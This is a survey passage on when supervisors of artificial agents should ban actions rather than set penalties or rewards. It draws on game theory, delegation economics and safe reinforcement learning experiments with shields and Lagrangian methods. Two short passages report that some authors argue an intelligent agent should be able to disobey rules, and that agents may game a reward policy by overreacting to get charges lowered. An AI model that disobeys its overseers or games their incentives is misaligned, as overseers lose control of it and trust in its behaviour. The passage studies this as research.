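| | 2 plays a | 2 plays b | 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 plays a** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **1 plays b** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 6 |
| **1 plays c** | 0, 0 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose the players have settled on (c, c), for a total of 8. The best possible total is 9, when one plays b and the other plays c. A uniform rule cannot produce that outcome because it would have to allow both players both actions, and then both would play c. If the supervisor forbids c, the players can settle on (b, b), and the total falls to 4.

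With these payoffs, (a, a) is also an equilibrium without randomisation, with a total of 2, although Oesterle presents (c, c) as the only one. If S is measured at the worst equilibrium, forbidding c leaves S at 2, and forbidding a raises it to 8. The intended point holds if action a is removed from the game, because (c, c) is then the only equilibrium and forbidding c lowers S from 8 to 4.

In both versions, a supervisor that does not know the payoffs can badly misjudge the effect of forbidding c. This seemingly modest restriction is either harmless or halves the group's welfare, depending on which equilibrium the players were in before.

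### The same rule for everyone

In the first three-action game, a supervisor that could restrict each player separately could make one choose a and the other b. Their total payoff would be 5, but one player would get all of it and the other nothing. Uniform restrictions rule out this unequal split, but the total is then only 4.

Oesterle distinguishes two kinds of games. In a *coordination game*, the group does best when everyone acts alike, as when all drivers on a crowded road keep a steady speed without tailgating. Bans that apply equally to all agents suit these games because the supervisor can forbid every other action. In a *contribution game*, the group does best when agents do different things, such as taking different routes. The supervisor must then leave any action that even one agent should take open to all agents.

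Roughgarden's survey illustrates the difficulty with an example that the economist Pigou published in 1920. Drivers can choose between a wide road that always takes one hour and a narrow one that takes x hours if a share x of them use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and needs an hour. If half of them took the wide road, the average would fall to 45 minutes. But if either road were closed, every driver would still need an hour, so no uniform ban can help.

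Uniform restrictions can also solve some problems in which agents need to spread out, so Oesterle's conclusion that they can only solve coordination games is too strong. In Braess's paradox, closing the link to all drivers works. They then spread over the different routes by themselves because the more crowded route is slower. A uniform ban fails in Pigou's example because some drivers should still use the overcrowded road.

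Two more flexible kinds of rule can help in such cases. One is a *conditional* restriction, such as the earlier rule that whoever comes from the north waits, or Oesterle's example of a freeway open only to drivers who will stay on it for more than 20 miles. The other is a *randomised* restriction, which applies to agents chosen by lot. If a gate in Pigou's example admits each driver to the narrow road with probability 1/2, those admitted need 30 minutes, those turned away need an hour, and the average is the optimal 45 minutes. Nobody is worse off than before the gate. Oesterle notes that both kinds of rule are fair only in expectation, because any single decision still favours some agents over others. The lottery would even out for people who drive every day, but not for an agent that makes one important choice.

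### Social laws

Computer scientists had studied uniform restrictions for groups of agents long before, under the name *social laws*. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a building with about a hundred robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan for all of them, and robots that negotiated over every encounter would do little else. If every robot keeps to the right, however, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

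In their model, a social law is a list of actions, each with a condition under which it is forbidden. The designer chooses a set of important states, such as being at a certain workstation. A law is *useful* if an agent that obeys it can always find a plan that is guaranteed to take it from any of these states to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves the agent fewer ways to reach its goal.

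Shoham and Tennenholtz show this trade-off with traffic laws for robots on a square grid. Under the strictest law, all robots follow a single winding loop through every cell. They never collide, even if they cannot sense each other, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may have to pass through nearly all 10,000 cells to reach the one right behind it. A more permissive law adds a coarse network of one-way lanes and rules about who goes first at junctions, and requires robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. If there are few robots compared with the width of the grid, a trip that would take 100 steps on an empty grid takes roughly 300. The robots still never collide, and each plans its own route.

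Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that in Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory, a supervisor decides which events may happen but does not change what each event does. Under a social law, restrictions on the other agents do change what an agent's own action leads to, which matters when agents are self-interested. For example, a car turning left at a junction could crash, but traffic rules that restrict other drivers make the turn safe.

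Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known efficient method always works, but the designer only has to do it once, before the system starts. When several laws would work, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) uses minimality and simplicity to choose among them.

### Rules that agents want to break

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys, and they name this as one of the harder assumptions to relax. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) addresses the problem in two-player games, where a social law restricts the players' strategies. The players are cautious and judge each strategy by its worst possible outcome. A law is *stable* if neither player has a reason to break it as long as the other obeys. Tennenholtz proves that some games have a stable law even though no single prescribed pair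 of strategies would be stable, and that other games have no stable law. A later paper, *On social constraints for rational agents* (Tennenholtz, 1999), studies rational agents who must obey the designer's laws, a setting related to the later work on restricted games.

The bans that improved welfare earlier in this section are all unstable, because an agent gains by breaking them while the others comply. A driver who used the closed link in Braess's network would arrive in one hour instead of 1.5. A player who chose b while the other kept to a or c would earn 5 instead of 2. A firm that broke the cap while its rival respected it could raise its profit from 1,458 to about 1,640.

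If a ban leads to an outcome that was not an equilibrium of the original game, at least one agent could gain by switching to another action. That action must be a forbidden one, because no agent can gain by switching to an action that is still allowed. Someone therefore has to enforce the ban for as long as it is in place. The exception is a ban that only selects among existing equilibria. For example, forbidding a in the game from Oesterle's thesis leads to (c, c), which was already an equilibrium, so neither player has a reason to go back to a while the other stays at c. "Drive on the right" is a rule of this kind and is largely self-enforcing.

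### Preventing violations and punishing them

Research on norms for artificial agents distinguishes two ways to enforce a rule. *Regimentation* makes a violation impossible, as a shield or an action mask does, while *sanctioning* leaves the forbidden action available and punishes agents that take it. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat this choice as a problem in game theory. Because sanctions are a form of reward shaping, it is the same choice as the one between restrictions and penalties.

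In the first three-action game, a player who expects the other to play a or c can earn 5 with b and 2 without it, so a fine for playing b has to exceed 3 to have the same effect as a ban. A smaller fine acts more like a price. If the fine is 2, one player can pay it and still earn 3 while the other earns nothing, and this is an equilibrium. If the supervisor detects only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 30. The supervisor also has to know how much the agents care about the fine. A ban requires none of these calculations once the supervisor has decided what to forbid. A later section covers measured comparisons with road tolls, where the results are more mixed.

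Regimentation also has drawbacks. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) notes that it reduces the agents' autonomy, and *Governing Governance* (2017) names two others. The supervisor must be able to build a hard constraint into the agents or their surroundings, and a hard constraint allows no exceptions. A driver taking someone to hospital may have good reason to break the speed limit, but can't do so in a car built never to exceed it. The designer could add an exception to the rule for emergencies, but only for those that somebody foresaw.

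Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey. They distinguish direct violations, justified exceptions, civil disobedience and trolling, and propose a different response to each. For example, the supervisor would waive the penalty for a justified exception, but would punish civil disobedience and record it as a sign that the rule may need reform. A supervisor that uses masking gets no such signal, because agents cannot choose forbidden actions. One that replaces forbidden actions after the agent has chosen them can at least record what each agent tried to do.

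## When limiting choice works better than paying for good choices

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the *delegation problem*, in which a *principal* needs a decision from an agent that knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can neither pay nor fine the agent, and can only choose which decisions to permit. Most models of this problem have a single agent, so they leave out the equilibrium effects described in the previous section.

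### A cap on a biased expert

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the problem to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. The agent observes a state θ, such as how much money a project needs, and the principal does not. The agent picks an action from a set the principal permits. A large set lets the agent use what it knows, but also follow its own bias. Holmström proved that the best permitted set is an interval if all states in a range are equally likely, losses grow with the square of the error, and the bias is constant. When the agent always wants too much, the principal sets a cap and allows everything below it.

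According to Ball and Gao, the best cap is the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the state is high enough for the agent to hit the cap. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1, the principal wants the action to equal the state, and the agent wants it to be higher by b. The agent hits a cap c whenever the state is above c − b, and the average state above that point is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting c equal to this average gives c = 1 − b, so for a bias of 0.2 the best cap is 0.8.

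The numbers for this example are the author's own arithmetic. The principal's loss is the squared difference between the action and the state.

- **Free choice:** The agent always picks 0.2 too much, which costs 0.2² = 0.0400.
- **A cap at 0.8:** In states up to 0.6 the agent still overshoots by 0.2, which contributes 0.0240 to the average. In higher states it picks 0.8, and those errors contribute 0.0053. The total is about 0.0293.
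- **A fixed action of 0.5:** The principal makes no use of what the agent knows and loses the variance of the state, 1/12, or about 0.0833.

The cap removes about a quarter of the loss from free choice, while the fixed action more than doubles that loss. A restriction that is too tight can be much worse than none. The best cap falls as the bias grows, and once the bias reaches 0.5, the principal does best by ignoring the agent and fixing the action at 0.5.

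Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, work out the best permitted set for a much wider range of preferences. They show that an interval is still best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned, but that otherwise the best set can have gaps. Ball and Gao cite an earlier result in which the agent's bias changes so strongly with the state that the principal should permit only two actions. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, give general conditions under which such menus are best, and mention hospitals that let volunteers choose only among set shifts.

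Unlike the simple example, Ball and Gao's model requires the agent to spend effort to learn the state. The agent has little reason to do so if the permitted range is narrow. The principal can respond by forbidding the action the agent would choose without investigating. An uninformed agent then has to settle for an action it likes less, so it has more reason to learn the state. At some levels of required effort, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one.

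### A charge in place of the cap

Now let the principal charge the agent 0.4 per unit of action. The agent picks the action a that minimises

(a − θ − 0.2)² + 0.4ma,

where m is how much the agent cares about the charge, relative to what the principal assumed. The solution is a = θ + 0.2(1 − m). If m is 1, the agent picks exactly θ and the loss is zero, although the principal never learns θ. For any other m the loss is 0.04(1 − m)². These losses count only errors in the action, since the principal could hand the money back as a fixed sum.

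| Weight the agent gives the charge (m) | Loss with charge | Loss with cap at 0.8 | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0293 |
| **0.1** | 0.0324 | 0.0293 | 0.0247 |
| **0.5** | 0.0100 | 0.0293 | 0.0100 |
| **1** | 0 | 0.0293 | 0.0027 |
| **2** | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 |
| **3** | 0.1600 | 0.0293 | 0.1600 |

The cap beats the charge only when m is below about 0.14 or above about 1.86. The principal could overestimate the agent's sensitivity almost sevenfold and still do better with the charge. If some agents ignore the charge completely and the rest value it as assumed, the charge has the lower average loss until 73% ignore it. So moderate doubt about how agents value rewards is a poor reason to prefer restrictions.

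For learning programs, however, uncertainty about m can be very large. If a designer multiplies all of an agent's rewards by ten, the agent ranks its options as before and behaves the same. But a charge of fixed size is now only a tenth as large relative to those rewards, so m is 0.1 and the cap works better. The supervisor could not have learned this from the agent's behaviour before the charge. Oesterle argues more generally that reward shaping works only if agents respond about equally to rewards and the supervisor has enough resources to increase the incentives until they respond, and that many applications violate both assumptions. A later section covers how unequal responses affected fairness in experiments with tolls.

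A principal that can try again can correct the charge. In the example, the average action is 0.7 − 0.2m, so the principal can work out m from the average and change the charge to 0.4/m. This fails if the agent ignores money altogether. It also fails if the agent anticipates the change, because it can overreact for a while to get its charge lowered. Oesterle warns that agents may exploit a reward policy in this way.

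The principal can also use both instruments. Adding the cap to the charge leaves the principal 0.0027 worse off when the charge works perfectly and 0.0107 better off when the agent ignores the charge. The cap therefore gives some protection against indifferent agents at a small loss, but it doesn't protect the principal from agents that overreact.

### Agents whose biases nobody knows

The cap also depends on an estimate, because the principal has to know the bias to set it. If the agent wants 0.2 less than the principal, it never reaches the cap, so the cap has no effect. If the bias is 0.8, the agent always picks 0.8 and the loss is 0.1733, which doesn't increase if the bias is larger. With the charge, the loss would be 0.36 at a bias of 0.8, even with m at 1, and it would keep growing with the bias.

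Suppose half the agents have a bias of 0.1 and half a bias of 0.3, and the principal cannot tell them apart. The same arithmetic gives a best single cap of about 0.776, with an average loss of 0.0332. If the principal knew each agent's bias and set individual caps, the loss would be only slightly lower, at 0.0313. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* proves more generally that when the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, one cap for all agents is optimal, whatever the distribution of their preferences. Uniform restrictions may therefore cause less loss than their rigidity suggests, at least where agents don't need to do different things.

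Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, assumes that the principal has no estimate of the agent's bias and wants the rule that does best against the worst preferences the agent might have. That rule restricts many decisions together. For example, a school may not know whether a teacher is lenient, harsh or fond of extreme grades. If it requires that the top 10% of students get an A and the next 15% an A−, each of these teachers does best by ranking the students honestly.

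Frankel (2011), an earlier version of *Aligned Delegation*, calculates how well ranking works when the states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent ranks N states, and the rule assigns the action j/(N + 1) to the j-th lowest. The average loss per decision is 1/(6(N + 1)). With one decision this is 1/12, the same as with the fixed action. With five it is 0.0278, slightly less than with the cap at 0.8, and with ten it is 0.0152.

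If the principal knows that the bias is constant but doesn't know its size, it can give the agent more freedom and fix only the total, as when a school requires a class average of 3.0. In the uniform example, the loss is then 1/(12N), or 0.0083 for ten decisions. A fixed total works badly with a teacher who likes to give everyone a B, because that teacher can meet the average without using any information about the students.

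Ranking requires that the agent see all the states before it acts and that it want higher actions in higher states, as the principal does. If decisions arrive one at a time, the principal can instead give the agent a list of actions to use up, one per decision. But the agent then has to weigh the current state against states it has not seen yet, and even an agent that would rank honestly may weigh them differently from the principal. A quota can also give the wrong result in a particular case. For example, if everybody in a class does excellent work, three quarters of the students still get less than an A−.

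Frankel adds that money would not help in the worst case, even if the principal knew the agent's exact views on grades. A "righteous" teacher would ignore the bonus and do what is best for the students, while an "apathetic" one would maximise the bonus first and consider the students second. These are the two extremes of m in the table. Judging a rule by its worst case favours restrictions because it gives full weight to those extremes, however unlikely they are. A principal with even a rough idea of m would often be better off with the charge.

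The principal would need to observe the same decision problem repeatedly to find out what the agents want, as Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) point out in *Robust Delegation*, which applies the worst-case test to a single decision. Agents that keep learning may have changed by the time the principal has enough observations.

### A ban as an infinite penalty

Formally, a ban is an infinite penalty. Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest value of u(a) − p(a), where u is its own utility and p is the penalty. If p is infinite for forbidden actions and zero for all others, the agent chooses as if the forbidden actions did not exist, whatever u is. Programs that apply action masks often set the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity before converting scores into probabilities, which gives those actions probability zero.

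An agent that weighs only expected gains and losses breaks a rule whenever its gain is larger than qP, where P is a finite penalty and q is the probability of incurring it. If q is one in twenty, a penalty of 100 amounts to an expected loss of only 5. If the penalty also arrives 200 steps later and the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, the expected loss shrinks to about 0.67 at the time of the choice, and the agent will break the rule for any larger gain.

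If no gain can exceed G, a penalty above G/q deters every agent that calculates perfectly and values the penalty as assumed. But many learning agents choose at random, with better actions more likely. Under one common formula, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so no finite penalty reduces the chance of breaking the rule to zero. For example, an agent with one permitted and one forbidden action that expects to be 5 worse off by breaking the rule still breaks it 0.67% of the time.

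An infinite penalty has to apply to actions rather than outcomes. If it applied to collisions, and every action carried even a tiny risk of one, every action would have an expected value of minus infinity, so careful driving would score no better than reckless driving.

A principal that cannot fine anyone can still make an action unattractive without forbidding it. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, study rules that attach pointless paperwork to certain choices. The best arrangement can include this paperwork even though it also hurts the principal, because an agent that expects it is harder to recruit.

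### The case for rewards

An agent will sometimes accept a finite penalty and act anyway, which can benefit the group. Suppose an action harms others by 6, and the agent's gain from it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Only the agent knows its gain on each occasion. With no rule, the agent always acts, and the group loses 1 per occasion on average. With a ban, the result is 0. With a penalty of 6, the agent acts only when its gain exceeds the harm, and the group gains 0.8 per occasion on average. Any penalty between 2 and 10 beats the ban, so the supervisor doesn't need to set it precisely.

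A ban works better than a penalty when the harm is far greater than any possible gain. If the harm is 600 and the supervisor sets the penalty at 9.9 because it slightly underestimates the largest gain, the agent still acts on one occasion in a hundred. The group then loses an average of about 5.9 per occasion. Most collisions between robots are probably closer to this case.

Rewards can also vary continuously with behaviour. The cap at 0.8 has no effect in states below 0.6, where the agent overshoots by the full 0.2, while the charge corrects the action in every state. A supervisor that charges for harm doesn't need a complete list of bad actions. If drivers pay for the delay they cause, the charge covers manoeuvres that nobody thought to forbid, as long as the supervisor can measure the delay and trace it to the right driver.

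Oesterle, who argues for restrictions, concedes much of this. If a supervisor doesn't know the agents' preferences, it cannot achieve social welfare without leaving them some autonomy. Agents solving their own problems may also find solutions that a single supervisor could not compute for all of them. Oesterle therefore suggests that the supervisor choose the smallest of the interventions that work equally well.

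### Prices and quantities

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asks when a planner should order a certain quantity and when it should set a price and let producers decide how much to make. If the planner knows everything, both give the same result. Finding the right price is no easier than finding the right quantity, because both require the same information. The results differ when production costs turn out higher or lower than the planner expected.

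Let B″ be the curvature of the benefits, which is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Let C″ be the curvature of the costs, which is positive because each extra unit costs more. If σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the cost of an extra unit, the advantage of the price is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

The price is better when costs curve more sharply than benefits, and the order is better when benefits curve more sharply.

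Suppose each unit costs 4 more than expected. An order leaves output unchanged, while a price leads the producer to cut it by 4/C″. The ideal cut is 4/(C″ + |B″|). If C″ is 3 and |B″| is 1, the ideal cut is 1 and the price produces a cut of 1.33, which is much closer than no cut. If C″ is 1 and |B″| is 3, the ideal cut is still 1, but the price produces a cut of 4, which is further from the ideal than no cut. The producer overreacts because it ignores how quickly the benefits fall away.

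Benefits curve sharply wherever there is a threshold. Weitzman's examples include a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights, and a factory where a shortage of one kind of ball bearing leaves other machines idle. The narrow aisle from earlier sections also has a threshold, because a second robot entering it causes a crash. A price that gets the number of robots only roughly right is no use there. Prices work better when many producers with independent costs make goods that can replace one another, because a single price leads high-cost producers to make less and low-cost ones to make more. Traffic spread over a large network looks more like this case.

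Weitzman also argues that a price can go disastrously wrong more easily than an order. When the cost of an extra unit hardly changes with output, a small mistake in the price produces a large mistake in the quantity.

However, Weitzman's order leaves the producer no choice, like the fixed action of 0.5 in the earlier example. A cap uses some of the agent's knowledge, so the comparison understates how well restrictions can work. A supervisor could also limit only the total and let agents trade their shares, but *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed individual limits can be more efficient when one agent's output is not a perfect substitute for another's.

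### Work that is hard to measure

Rewards have another problem when an agent has several tasks and the supervisor can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill what the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when good performance on one task is hard to measure, a strong reward for another task draws effort away from the first, and a fixed wage can be the best contract.

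They then ask when an employer should forbid outside activities, such as personal business during working hours. The employer can ban an activity but cannot monitor how much time an employee spends on it. In their model, the total hours an employee works depend only on the commission, so each hour of personal business means one less hour on the employer's task. An employee with commission α spends time on an outside activity until another hour of it is worth only α. The employer should permit the activity if the employee's total benefit from that time exceeds what the same hours would have produced at work.

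Suppose an hour at work produces 10, and t hours of an outside activity are worth 12t − t² to the employee.

- With a commission of 2, the employee spends 5 hours on the activity and gets 35 from it. Those hours would have produced 50 at work, so the employer should ban it.
- With a commission of 9, the employee spends 1.5 hours on it and gets 15.75, compared with 15 at work, so the employer should allow it.

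The activity is the same in both cases, and a little of it is always worthwhile, but a poorly rewarded employee overdoes it and the employer can only allow it or ban it. Employers therefore give more freedom to employees with stronger rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best commission falls as performance becomes harder to measure, because the employee's pay then depends more on luck. Where rewards are weak, employers rely on constraints instead, and Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to this. For a supervisor of learning agents, restrictions are therefore most useful where it cannot score good behaviour reliably but can still recognise the actions it wants to exclude.

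Some evidence from companies fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, in which how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. A firm can more easily stop its own staff than independent representatives from selling competitors' products. But the evidence is indirect, and Holmstrom and Milgrom offer a second explanation that involves no bans. Customer goodwill is also hard to measure. A firm that employs its sales staff owns that goodwill, so it can pay low commissions without the staff neglecting sales to protect an asset of their own.

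## Safety experiments: action limits compared with penalties

The penalties in the previous section stayed fixed once the principal had set them. Research on safe reinforcement learning offers another alternative to action limits, a penalty that changes during training. The designer decides how much unsafe behaviour to allow, and the training program adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within that amount.

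### A budget for violations

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost to the usual model, such as 1 for every collision, and a budget d. If J_R is the average total reward of a policy and J_C its average total cost, the agent must

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) extends this to a *constrained Markov game*, in which a team shares one reward, one cost and one budget.

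Because the budget limits an average, the best policy may include violations. Suppose a warehouse robot can drive fast, earning a reward of 10 per run with an average of 0.2 collisions, or carefully, earning 6 with none. With a budget of 0.05 collisions per run, it does best by driving fast on a quarter of its runs, which earns 7 on average and uses the whole budget.

*Lagrangian methods* turn the budget into a penalty λ per unit of cost. The agent maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), and after each round of training the program updates the penalty:

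λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, at a rate set by η. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, the penalised problem with the right λ has the same optimal value as the constrained one. In the example, the right λ is 20, which makes driving fast and driving carefully equally good.

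The penalty takes many rounds to change the robot's behavior. If λ starts at 0 and η is 1, λ grows by 0.15 per round, so the robot drives fast for the first 134 rounds. At 100 runs per round, it has about 2,680 collisions in that time. A step size of 10 cuts this to 280, but λ then overshoots further. With η = 1, even a budget of zero would allow about 2,000 collisions. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the robot finds the best policy for each λ immediately.

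Once λ is near 20, the robot keeps switching between the two ways of driving. Its average over many rounds meets the budget, but training may stop on the policy with 0.2 collisions per run. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* mentions refined update rules that damp these oscillations. According to *ProSh* (2025), Lagrangian methods can converge towards a safe policy but don't formally guarantee safety, either during training or for the finished policy.

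### Constrained policy optimisation, alone and in teams

*Constrained policy optimisation*, or CPO, which Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to stay within the budget at every update. It allows only small changes to the policy, for which it can predict the effect on reward and cost. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, each update picks the change Δ that solves

maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

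g and b describe how reward and cost respond to a change in the policy, and c is how far the current cost exceeds the budget. The last condition keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's. If no change meets both conditions, the multi-agent version takes a step that only reduces cost.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced that version, MACPO, which updates the agents one after another, with each update taking account of those already made. The paper proved that, in theory, every update improves the reward and satisfies the constraints. It also introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a tuned penalty to the multi-agent algorithm MAPPO. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MAPPO-Lagrangian as faster on most difficult tasks and easy to implement, but not guaranteed to satisfy hard constraints.

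MACPO's guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Zheng and colleagues point out that the program estimates costs from samples and uses approximations, so a neural network trained this way can still violate the constraint on any given run. If a robot collides in one run out of five, for example, there is about an 11% chance that ten test runs will include no collisions.

In a team, a shared penalty also does not show which agent should change. Zheng and colleagues tested this with three simulated agents that push a package past an obstacle. To avoid the obstacle, one agent may have to push sideways while the others keep pushing forward. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, their corrections can conflict and leave the package stuck.

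The paper's own method, SafeDiSTL, adds a penalty only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the same run, and splits it among the agents according to how strongly each one's action at that moment affected the safety margin. The table shows results with one obstacle after 15 million training steps, averaged over six training runs, each tested from 500 starting positions.

| Method | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Did both |
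|---|---|---|---|
| **MAPPO, reward only** | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| **MACPO** | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| **MAPPO-Lagrangian** | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| **SafeDiSTL** | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian tripled the share of runs without contact, but it more than halved the share that reached the goal. The share that did both was no higher than without a penalty. SafeDiSTL did much better, but its finished policies still hit the obstacle in 18% of runs. With three obstacles, they hit at least one in 82.6% of runs.

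In a second task, four agents had to stay within communication range of each other while passing obstacles. SafeDiSTL kept them connected throughout in 54.7% of runs and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 56.6%, though SafeDiSTL's agents reached the destination more often.

Penalties worked far better in a traffic simulation, where six agents controlled the flow of vehicles into a central district. All the constrained methods nearly eliminated overcrowding. With SafeDiSTL, agents completed 71.4% as many trips as unconstrained agents, compared with 47.6% with MACPO and 42.5% with MAPPO-Lagrangian. Traffic is probably an easier case for penalties because a district fills up gradually, whereas a package is either touching an obstacle or not.

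Zheng and colleagues show how far penalties fall short of a hard limit, but they did not test a shield, so their results don't show how much one would have reduced performance. SafeDiSTL also has to calculate how each action affects later states, which requires a differentiable model or many extra simulator runs. This removes one of the usual advantages of penalties.

### Shields and penalties side by side

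*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. A single agent travels through a simulated city to a fixed goal. In half of all runs, chosen at random, it is school time and pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The larger of two maps also has a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route is a long detour. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous move 30% of the time regardless of what it chooses, which makes late braking dangerous.

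The shield works on whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. A manoeuvre of ten steps that are each 99% safe has only about a 90% chance of ending safely, yet a shield that checks one step at a time can allow all ten. Ascari and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the chance that each manoeuvre ends safely. Their shield uses this estimate to make dangerous choices rare without ruling them out, as the probabilistic logic shield described earlier also does.

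Before the main comparison, the rival methods were tested with a range of settings. All the agents in the table chose between manoeuvres. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, discounted for the time taken. The violations are totals for a training run.

| Method | Return, large map | Violations, large map | Return, small map | Violations, small map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed penalty of 0.1** | 0 | 140 | 0.72 | 112 |
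| **Fixed penalty of 1** | 0 | 145 | 0.68 | 99 |
| **Lagrangian, zero budget, step size 0.01** | 0.61 | 817 | 0.74 | 88 |
| **Lagrangian, zero budget, step size 0.05** | 0.20 | 370 | 0.73 | 95 |
| **Lagrangian, zero budget, step size 0.15** | 0 | 206 | 0.70 | 86 |

On the large map, the penalties did not achieve both safety and success at the task. When λ grew slowly, the agent learned the route but committed over 800 violations in the process. When λ grew quickly, it committed a quarter as many but never learned to reach the goal, probably because the penalty became severe before the agent had found the detour, so it had little to gain from travelling. On the small map, making a fixed penalty ten times as large reduced violations by only about 12%.

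In the main comparison, with ten training runs per method, the shielded agent learned the task on both maps. When the network learned its estimates during training, the agent committed 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent on the large map and 80% fewer on the small one. With a network trained beforehand, it committed almost no violations on the large map and 99% fewer than the Lagrangian agent on the small one. The 83% and 80% figures are fairer because the pretrained network had already learned from experience on the same maps.

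The form of the restriction also mattered. On the small map, an agent with a one-step shield committed four times as many violations as an agent whose manoeuvre shield was still learning. On the large map, agents that chose single steps never learned to reach the goal, with or without a shield, so part of the success on that map came from planning in manoeuvres, which the Lagrangian agent in the comparison could also do.

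Other recent experiments had similar results. *ProSh* reports fewer violations with its probabilistic shield even early in training, although its guarantee depends on how accurately the program has learned to predict costs. In the small grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent that had to avoid lava eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In another task, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid an adversary, while the shielded agent learned quickly.

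### What the shielded agent knows in advance

These comparisons are not entirely fair to penalties. A shielded agent usually starts with information about which actions are dangerous, while a penalised one has to find out by taking them. In the city experiment, the agents observed only their own position and whether it was school time. The shield also used sensors for the four neighbouring cells. Ascari and colleagues assumed that these sensors were noise-free and that the safety rules were correct.

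*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) states that its experimental comparison with CPO and a Lagrangian method is not directly fair. Its shield starts with a backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to keep the system safe, and the other two methods have neither. The shield also learns a statistical model of how the system moves. It prevented all violations once this model was accurate, but some occurred before that.

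Such experiments therefore measure the value of a restriction together with the value of the knowledge behind it. They also take place in small simulated worlds where that knowledge is correct. If the designers of a real warehouse left a hazard out of the model, a shield would let the robots drive into that hazard every day. A robot trained with penalties could learn to avoid the hazard after its first accidents, provided a sensor detected them.

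There is even less evidence for groups of agents. The multi-agent shield experiments described earlier mostly compared shields with fixed penalties. With 12 agents, around 40 collisions occurred under penalties and none under shields. Adalat and colleagues also trained Lagrangian and CPO-based learners in their six environments, but their main comparison plots only the rewards of shielded agents, and they rely on the proof to establish safety.

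### Masking, replacement and projection on a drone

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues compares the three ways of enforcing a restriction. It uses two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. For each task, they computed a set of states from which a safe action always exists and used it for all three methods. They trained agents with five algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. The unrestricted agents received no separate penalty for leaving the safe set, so the benchmark does not test penalties as an alternative.

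All three methods prevented every violation, while the unrestricted agents still committed some after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward of the three and intervened much less often than projection.

Projection performed poorly because it picks actions at the edge of the safe range. The agent then tends to have fewer safe actions at the next step, and a few bad proposals in a row can leave it with hardly any. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the program unable to find a permitted action, so it had to fall back on an earlier solution.

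Masking is easy when an agent chooses from a short list of actions, and it performed well in that setting. The drone's controls are continuous, so Krasowski and colleagues had to devise a new form of masking. It shrinks the range of each control around a common centre, so it also excludes safe actions whenever the safe set has a different shape. The weaker results on the drone may be due more to this simplification than to masking itself. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement for continuous controls but warn that results from two simple tasks are not conclusive.

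### Effects on learning

A restriction leaves the agent fewer actions to try, which often speeds up learning. In the same benchmark, restricted agents earned more reward at the start of training and learned about as fast as unrestricted ones or faster. But an agent that never takes an unsafe action also learns less about how its environment works, which can be a drawback.

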